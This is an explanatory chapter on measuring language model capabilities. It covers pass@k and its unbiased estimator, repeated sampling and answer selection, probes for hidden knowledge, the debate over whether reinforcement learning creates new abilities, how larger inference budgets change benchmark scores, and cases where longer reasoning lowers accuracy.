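A scaffold works partly by giving the model extra attempts. A tester can do this without writing any software, by giving the model the same prompt many times at a temperature above zero and collecting the answers. Repeated sampling reveals abilities that a single answer would usually miss, but it also gives a model without the relevant knowledge more chances to produce a correct answer by luck.

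### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, it gets all k attempts wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. They created HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. On one problem, Codex had only a 0.005 chance of success per attempt. A single attempt would almost always fail and make the problem look too hard for Codex, but a hundred attempts would include a correct program about 39 percent of the time.

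Codex solved 28.8 percent of the 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. If it had had a 28.8 percent chance on every problem, ten samples each would have solved about 97 percent of them. Its chances must therefore have ranged from near certainty on some problems to almost zero on others. Because chances can vary this much within a benchmark, the average pass@1 is not enough to calculate its pass@100.

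In practice p is unknown. A tester could draw exactly k answers to each problem and check whether any is right, but the result would be very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random choice of k answers from the n would miss all of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of those contain only wrong answers. The estimate for one problem is therefore

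pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average. Any k of the n independent samples are themselves k independent samples, so each choice of k has the correct expected value. Averaging over all the choices keeps that value and removes much of the noise. Suppose 3 of 20 samples are correct and the tester wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 samples, and 6,188 of them contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 0.60.

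Putting the observed success rate, 0.15, straight into the first formula gives 0.56, but estimates made this way are too low on average. For example, suppose that p is 0.5 and the tester draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The probability of getting no correct answers is 0.25, of getting one is 0.5, and of getting two is 0.25. The first formula, applied to the observed success rate, gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

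The best temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. At low temperatures, most of a hundred attempts are wasted on repeats.

### A thousand failures

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts, its success rate could still be above zero. A model with success rate p would fail every time with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. For n failures in n attempts, the limit is roughly 3/n.

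A 0.3 percent success rate is negligible for someone who asks the model once, but not for someone who can ask a thousand times and recognise a correct answer. If the true rate were at the 0.3 percent limit, a thousand attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer.

As with any failed test, the bound applies only to the prompt and settings used, including *top-p sampling*. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens at each step until they cover 95 percent of the probability, and discards the rest. If every correct answer needs a discarded token, sampling will never produce a correct answer, even though the model gave those tokens some probability.

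### How guessing inflates the score

Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 94 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.94. A pass@10 score on a multiple-choice benchmark therefore means very little unless the tester also reports the score from random guessing. Open questions have the same problem when the tester draws more samples. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time.

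One way to check for luck is to read the reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 24 of the 25 such problems had at least one sample with valid reasoning. On AIME, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. Most of these successes were therefore not just luck, although the AIME sample is tiny.

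Programs are harder to guess than numbers, but repeated sampling also raises the chance that a wrong program will pass the tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. If 1 percent of wrong programs passed them, a sample of 100 wrong programs would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that passed.

### Choosing one answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which answer was correct. A user who needs one answer has to choose among the samples. The simplest method is a *majority vote*, which takes the most common answer. Programs and essays rarely match exactly, so for these a scoring model can rate each sample and the user can take the highest-rated one, a method called *best-of-n*. For some tasks, a program can check the answers directly.

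Voting can fail no matter how many samples the user draws. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, at least one of ten samples is correct 97 percent of the time. But as the user draws more samples, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

A scoring model has trouble picking out correct answers when they are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct answer and one percent of the wrong ones. Among a thousand samples, it will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. More samples can keep raising *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, but they don't improve that ratio, so the accuracy of the chosen answers can stay flat.

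Chen and colleagues measured this difference on a version of Codex further trained on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample. When they drew a hundred samples and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. Choosing with the benchmark's own tests raised this to 77.5 percent, but a user with a new problem wouldn't usually have such tests.

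Brown and colleagues studied coverage on a larger scale in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent with one sample and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. When no program could check the answers, choosing among them by voting or with a scoring model stopped improving results after a few hundred samples. Researchers have since used heavy sampling to study what models know and what training adds. Developers have also put much of the extra computation into one long attempt instead of many short ones.

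### Answers that never appear

Sampling can only find answers that the model produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store facts that they don't express. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. The knowledge score, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If K is 1, the model knows the answer perfectly by this definition.

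Measures of *external* knowledge score each answer using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Measures of *internal* knowledge can also use *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these states whether an answer is correct. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal measure gives a higher average K than every external measure, by more than chance would explain.

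The researchers tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another model mark them. If the correct answer never appeared, they added it to the list. The questions used to train the probe shared no people or things with the test questions, so the probe could not simply learn the answers.

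The probe's K was higher than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent and was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the gap was 12.5 percent. K counts pairs, so a 40 percent gap doesn't mean that the models knew 40 percent more facts. An increase in K from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would be a 40 percent gap.

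One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them put only three of the eight pairs in the right order, while the probe ordered all eight correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

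On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9 percent of all the questions. Some of these cases could be luck, because a random ranking of one correct answer and ten wrong ones puts the correct one first one time in eleven. The comparison with external scores is stronger evidence, because both kinds of score ranked the same lists.

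The following table shows how much this could help a user. It gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models.

| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, taking the likeliest token each time | 21.2 |
| A random sample | 13.3 |
| Majority vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| The sample with the highest probability | 22.3 |
| The sample the probe ranks first | 23.7 |
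| The probe, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.3 |

A vote over 1,000 samples gained less than one point over a single answer. Using the probe to choose among the candidates gained 2.5 points. It would have gained 10.8 points, reaching 32.0 percent, if the correct answer had always been among them, but users can't add the correct answer without already knowing it. A perfect choice among the samples would score 44.3 percent, though that figure probably includes some lucky guesses.

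### Recognition, recall and knowing

Many people who can't remember a name would recognise it in a list, but whether such recognition counts as knowing is unsettled. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gives some reason to take recognition seriously as a form of knowledge. Dingeto showed eight models questions with candidate answers and read from their hidden states which candidate each model recognised as correct. The method was right 70 to 87 percent of the time for facts the models knew and 28 to 40 percent of the time for unknown facts, where chance was 25 percent. After training had removed a fact from a model, recognition fell to the level for unknown facts. The signal therefore seems to depend on something the model stores about the fact, not only on which candidate looks plausible.

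Other studies find that hidden states add little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a detector that already used information from the outputs. This raised the detector's chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one by 0.2 to 6 percentage points. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three points, which was within the noise.

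These results conflict with *Inside-Out* less than they seem to. They mostly concern whether a probe can separate right from wrong answers to different questions, where question difficulty already predicts a lot. K instead compares answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made both comparisons early in a model's reasoning. Hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

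Researchers can also study stored knowledge without looking inside the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one of two tasks, both of which begin with the original passage cut off just before the fact. The model *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. A question in one direction might be where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other might be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model attempts each task or question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

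GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined, because passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all four questions. A model with an independent 93 percent chance of passing each question would "know" only about 75 percent of the facts.

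Rare facts provide better evidence of a real recall problem. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. By the same standard, it could recall 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues also found that models did worse on reversed questions than on the original ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

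Reasoning can help models answer even simple factual questions that need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers to such questions from models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases, and the gap often widened as k grew. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so the extra computation helped even though the text carried no information. Full reasoning worked better, and most of its remaining benefit seemed to come from recalling related facts, since the model also improved with reasoning off when given a short list of the facts it had recalled earlier.

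A model may still know a fact that it fails to produce in a thousand attempts without reasoning. A strict definition of knowledge, like Calderon and colleagues', is best for predicting what ordinary users will get. Someone worried that a model might reveal dangerous information has more reason to use a loose one that counts a fact as known if any prompt or method can bring it out.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

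Further training can also help a model recall facts it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in ways that improved their recall. Developers more often apply this training to mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones appear more often. If it only makes existing abilities appear more often, it is a form of elicitation, and sampling the *base model* (the model before this training) many times should reveal the same abilities.

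Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, although the starting models for the last two had already had some instruction training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

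Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and had lost some rare ones. On AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Raising the trained models' temperature to match the base model's variety didn't close the gap between them. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, improved results at every k they tested.

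Part of the explanation is how the training works. If a model tries a problem eight times and always fails, every attempt gets the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. A model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem will succeed at least once in about 8 percent of these eight-attempt groups, but with a rate of 1 in 10,000, it will do so in fewer than 0.1 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that under ordinary training, a model therefore learns least from the problems where it most needs new reasoning, and that it needs some outside help first.

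Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models owed much of their success at large k to lucky answers. They proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. With another language model judging the reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. This result depends on the judge, which might wrongly reject a base model's disorderly but valid reasoning, although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues also read rare solutions themselves and found more valid reasoning in base models than the reply would suggest.

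Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a share s of a model's answers contain correct reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, so the average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. An answer with correct reasoning earns (1 − s)(α − β) more than this on average, and one with flawed reasoning earns s(α − β) less. Training therefore favors correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But the same would happen if training only made existing reasoning more likely, and if s is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce.

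Later experiments found that the total number of problems a model can solve may hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. The total still fell because more problems became unsolvable than solvable. When the training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves but also make it forget easier ones.

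Failing a problem 256 times doesn't show that a model can't solve it, only that its success rate is probably below 1.2 percent. A problem with a success rate of 0.2 percent has a 60 percent chance of appearing unsolvable in 256 attempts and a 40 percent chance of appearing solvable in the next 256, even without training. A fair comparison would therefore resample the base model too. Evidence for the other side has the same weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but 64 failures are consistent with a success rate of more than 4 percent, and a difference of one problem means little.

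The length of training and the starting model also matter. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a method that trains for longer. It kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept improving. The paper calls the first phase an expansion of the model's reasoning boundary, but also says that the new patterns were "dormant during pretraining", which sounds more like elicitation. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine skills in new ways if earlier training had taught each skill separately. Otherwise, it mostly amplified what the model could already do.

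Studies of models' internals haven't settled whether training gives them new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were near zero early in training and active by the end. It presents them as evidence of new abilities, though an inactive feature may already be present in the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since they concern different parts of the computation.

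The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts, and says that training expands capability only if it adds a problem to that set. But without a cutoff such as top-p, even a very weak model would eventually write every possible answer within its length limit, as the random program UNIFORM would. Training could then never expand capability by this definition. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) asks instead whether training changes which behaviors a model can practically reach, and argues that reward can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information.

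The dispute is easier to test when the sampling budget is stated. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in three, the model has gained a capability for anyone limited to a thousand attempts, even if the base model could have found the same solution with many more. The experiments suggest that short, standard training runs mostly make existing solutions more likely and lose some rare ones, while longer or better-designed training can solve problems that the base model missed at every budget tested. Sampling a base model heavily therefore helps predict what reinforcement learning will bring out, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

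## How larger compute budgets change what a model can solve

Repeated sampling uses extra computation to generate many separate answers. Recent models can also use it for one long attempt, in which they reason, use tools, find mistakes and try again, sometimes for tens of millions of tokens. Evaluators have often allowed far fewer tokens, so a model may fail a task only because it ran out of budget.

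### Where the tokens go

A long attempt usually starts with *reasoning tokens*, text that the model writes before it answers or acts. The model then makes a *tool call*, such as a command to run a program. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model reads the longer text, reasons again and makes another call. On a programming task, it might read some files, edit one, run the tests and revise the edit if a test fails.

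Most of the tokens in a long attempt are input, because the model rereads the whole history at every call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call reads 100,000, and the fifty calls together read about 2.5 million. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured this for models with an *effort setting*, which lets the user choose roughly how much a model reasons. On software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, going from low to extra-high effort nearly doubled the number of calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and multiplied the cost of input by about 3.5. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model, could solve both at low effort and with no reasoning, it made 5.4 calls with reasoning and 21.5 without, and cost 4.6 times as much without it.

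The history eventually becomes too long for the model's *context window*, the most text it can read at once. Scaffolds deal with this through *compaction*, in which the model summarises the earlier steps and the summary replaces them. The attempt can then continue well past the window, but the model loses any detail the summary leaves out.

A tester can also let the model submit another answer after a wrong one, or start several attempts in parallel. Parallel attempts are independent, so the model can't use mistakes in one to improve another, but those mistakes don't carry over either.

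### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied all of these methods together in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026). AISI tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. It also used its earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Stronger models have since replaced all 12.

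Each model made five independent attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold replied to every submission with "Your answer has been saved". In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it earned. This second kind of feedback comes from an *oracle*, a source with access to the right answer. Under both conditions, the scaffold then prompted the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different, up to 999 times. If a model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row, a second model ended the attempt.

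McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at a larger one. Some published tests limit time or the number of steps instead of tokens, so the researchers estimated how many tokens those limits allow. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, and its last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
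|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

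The raw gains are misleading because the budgets grew by different amounts. HealthBench's score hardly changed even though its budget rose more than 600-fold. TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37 percent, so a gain of 1.3 points is large for that increase. Projecting from a 37 percent increase to a tenfold one is rough, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the 10-million limit.

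The FrontierMath result is the least certain. Each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The cybersecurity tests had the largest budgets. In 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview), had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

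AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier article written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so large improvements require far more tokens. If each doubling adds three points, going from 40 to 70 percent takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens. On a chart with a logarithmic token scale, this looks like a steady climb. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warned that many people were misreading early charts of this kind. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average at AISI's 50-million-token limit.

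AISI also noted that results from METR, a research group that tests AI models, suggest such gains may not extend to all software engineering. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with this.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's average score can rise because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, a threshold that mostly excludes lucky successes. *Reliability* is the share of attempts at the tasks within reach that succeed, and *efficiency* is how few output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks. A model that solves four of ten tasks at least twice, and succeeds in 70 percent of its attempts at those four, has a reach of 40 percent and a reliability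 of 70 percent.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The analysis left out the network attack because it is a single task. According to a fitted trend, the newest model's reach exceeded the oldest's by 63 points on FrontierMath and 49 points on the hacking challenges, but by less than 4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest model used about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest to solve hacking challenges, but token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Such comparisons can hide improvement, because newer models also solve harder tasks that need more tokens. But on the 27 hacking challenges that all ten models could solve, McFadyen and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction, with the newest model using about 40 percent as many tokens as the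 oldest.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed budget may underestimate newer models by a growing amount. Their evidence is strongest for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so a small budget makes progress look slower than it is. The other three benchmarks showed no clear trend of this kind.

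Newer models may use more tokens without being less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second cause makes AI less competitive with human labor.

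### Submitting another answer

Resubmission improved results on all five main benchmarks. After the first submission, the share of attempts with at least one correct answer rose by 17.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. HealthBench awards partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.38 out of 1 as correct for this comparison.

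These gains are consistent with the tiny effects of a larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The earlier comparison allowed resubmission at both the usual and the raised budget, and most of the benefit on these two benchmarks came within three or four submissions. Published tests often allow only one submission, so the whole procedure helped much more relative to those tests than the table shows.

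Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models answered about 24 percent of questions correctly on the first submission. With further submissions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose to about 33 percent without feedback and nearly 50 percent with it. Without feedback, a model changes an answer only after identifying it as possibly wrong. Oracle feedback shows that the answer is wrong, which also eliminates it from later attempts.

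Some of the gain may therefore come from eliminating wrong answers. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, a model that tries a different number each time must find it within ten submissions. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but a short exact answer can still be easy to guess. The models took 12 or 13 submissions to get 90 percent of the gain on this benchmark, and many of these were short attempts. Only the reasoning behind the late successes could show whether the models were guessing or reconsidering the problem.

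Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission gained 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Most models never used the full budget. Without feedback, 92 to 100 percent of attempts on each main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens. Where a curve is flat, the model may have stopped producing new solutions long before the limit, and a different scaffold might have kept it searching.

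### Which answer should count

The study counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the condition without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or only the last submission, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. McFadyen and colleagues say SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected because models kept a correct repair once they had found it. This can only be true when the last submission is counted, since the first submission on SWE-Bench Pro scored 12.7 points lower than the best.

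Giving a model credit when any of its submissions is correct is fairer if the user could tell which one is correct. A programmer with a good set of tests can reject failed repairs until one passes, and someone trying to break into a computer knows when they have succeeded. For them, a score with oracle feedback is fairly realistic, provided that failed attempts don't matter much. A patient with a medical question has no oracle and will probably act on the first or last answer, so scoring the best of several submissions overstates how useful the model would be to them. This gap may be partly recoverable, since a language model choosing among the submissions closed much of it on some benchmarks in a small pilot.

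### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or split them evenly across ten. McFadyen and colleagues call these *serial* and *parallel* allocation. They compared the two at the same total budget and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the parallel figures are pass@10 scores.

| Benchmark | One attempt (percent solved) | Ten shorter attempts (percent solved) |
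|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |

At the full budget, ten attempts did better than one on every benchmark. The advantage appeared at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, but if each attempt at a software repair gets only a tenth of the budget, the model may run out before it finishes reading the code.

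Newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one at the full budget. Newer models seem to make better use of a long attempt, and they also leave fewer unsolved tasks that another attempt could solve.

The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and its scores varied a lot around those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because the scores were too low about as often as they were too high. Such errors cancel in an average, but not when only the best of many scores counts. About 17 percent of scores were too high by more than 0.20, and an answer that deserved 0.2 would need an error of only 0.18 to pass the 0.38 threshold. If the errors were independent, ten such answers would have about an 84 percent chance of including at least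 one false pass. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but they still inflate the parallel score.

This problem is negligible on Humanity's Last Exam. In a check, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain a 19-point gain.

### Budgets beyond the range used in training

A model's training may limit how much computation it can use. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, imagines a model that reasoned for up to 100,000 tokens per task during reinforcement learning. When tested with larger budgets, the model may stop improving at 100,000 tokens, even if allowed a billion, or it may keep improving at a million and beyond. Tillman calls the second case *compute extrapolation*. He believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked it, and that developers began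 to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

Tillman sets the limit of the training range, N, so that 99 percent of the training computation went to tasks that each used no more than N. Without this threshold, one unusually long task could extend the range without teaching the model much. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving, so a model that improves up to 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.

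The *slope* compares the gains beyond N with those below it. The tester fits a curve f to the scores at budgets up to N and extends it. At a larger budget C, the slope is the number p that satisfies

measured score = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose the fitted curve gives a score of 50 percent at a compute budget of N and predicts 60 percent at 10N. If the model actually scores 55 percent at 10N, the slope p is 0.5, because the extra computation brought half the predicted gain. A slope of 0 means the extra computation brought no gain, and a slope of 1 means the earlier trend continued.

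Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise. AISI's results fit this expectation but can't confirm it, because outsiders don't know how much computation developers use per task in training. AISI found that recent models can make use of 10 to 50 times the usual evaluation budget, which might still be within the training range if developers have started to train on longer tasks. Under either explanation, the budget at which an old model stopped improving is a poor guide to where a new one will stop.

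### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks created to find out when this happens. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to answer how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probabilities, and its accuracy on the code version improved with longer reasoning when the researchers controlled the budget.

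The written reasoning suggests that models erred partly because they tried to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. Familiar wording could also mislead them. One question mentioned a room of people with a 50.7 percent chance of a shared birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models treated the question as the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated solution.

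In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but were weaker predictors. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In *controlled overthinking*, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In *natural overthinking*, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. The largest drop was in natural overthinking, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent on counting questions with five distractions. This method gives weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that gets confused early may write more as a result, and cutting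 its reasoning short wouldn't necessarily have led to the right answer.

The two methods gave clearly different results on logic puzzles that require matching people to their properties. In the natural comparison, where models chose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate for all three of the models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. When they controlled the budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the budget grew, while o3's results were mostly noise.

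These tasks are deliberately unusual, and accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The models date from 2025, and the budgets were thousands of tokens, not millions. The results show that extra reasoning can lower accuracy, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

### Higher effort settings

Sun and colleagues looked for the same problem in newer models, testing eight at several effort settings on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. Higher effort usually raised the average score. On a mathematics competition, for example, GPT-5.6-luna scored 75.7 percent at low effort and 96.7 percent at extra-high effort.

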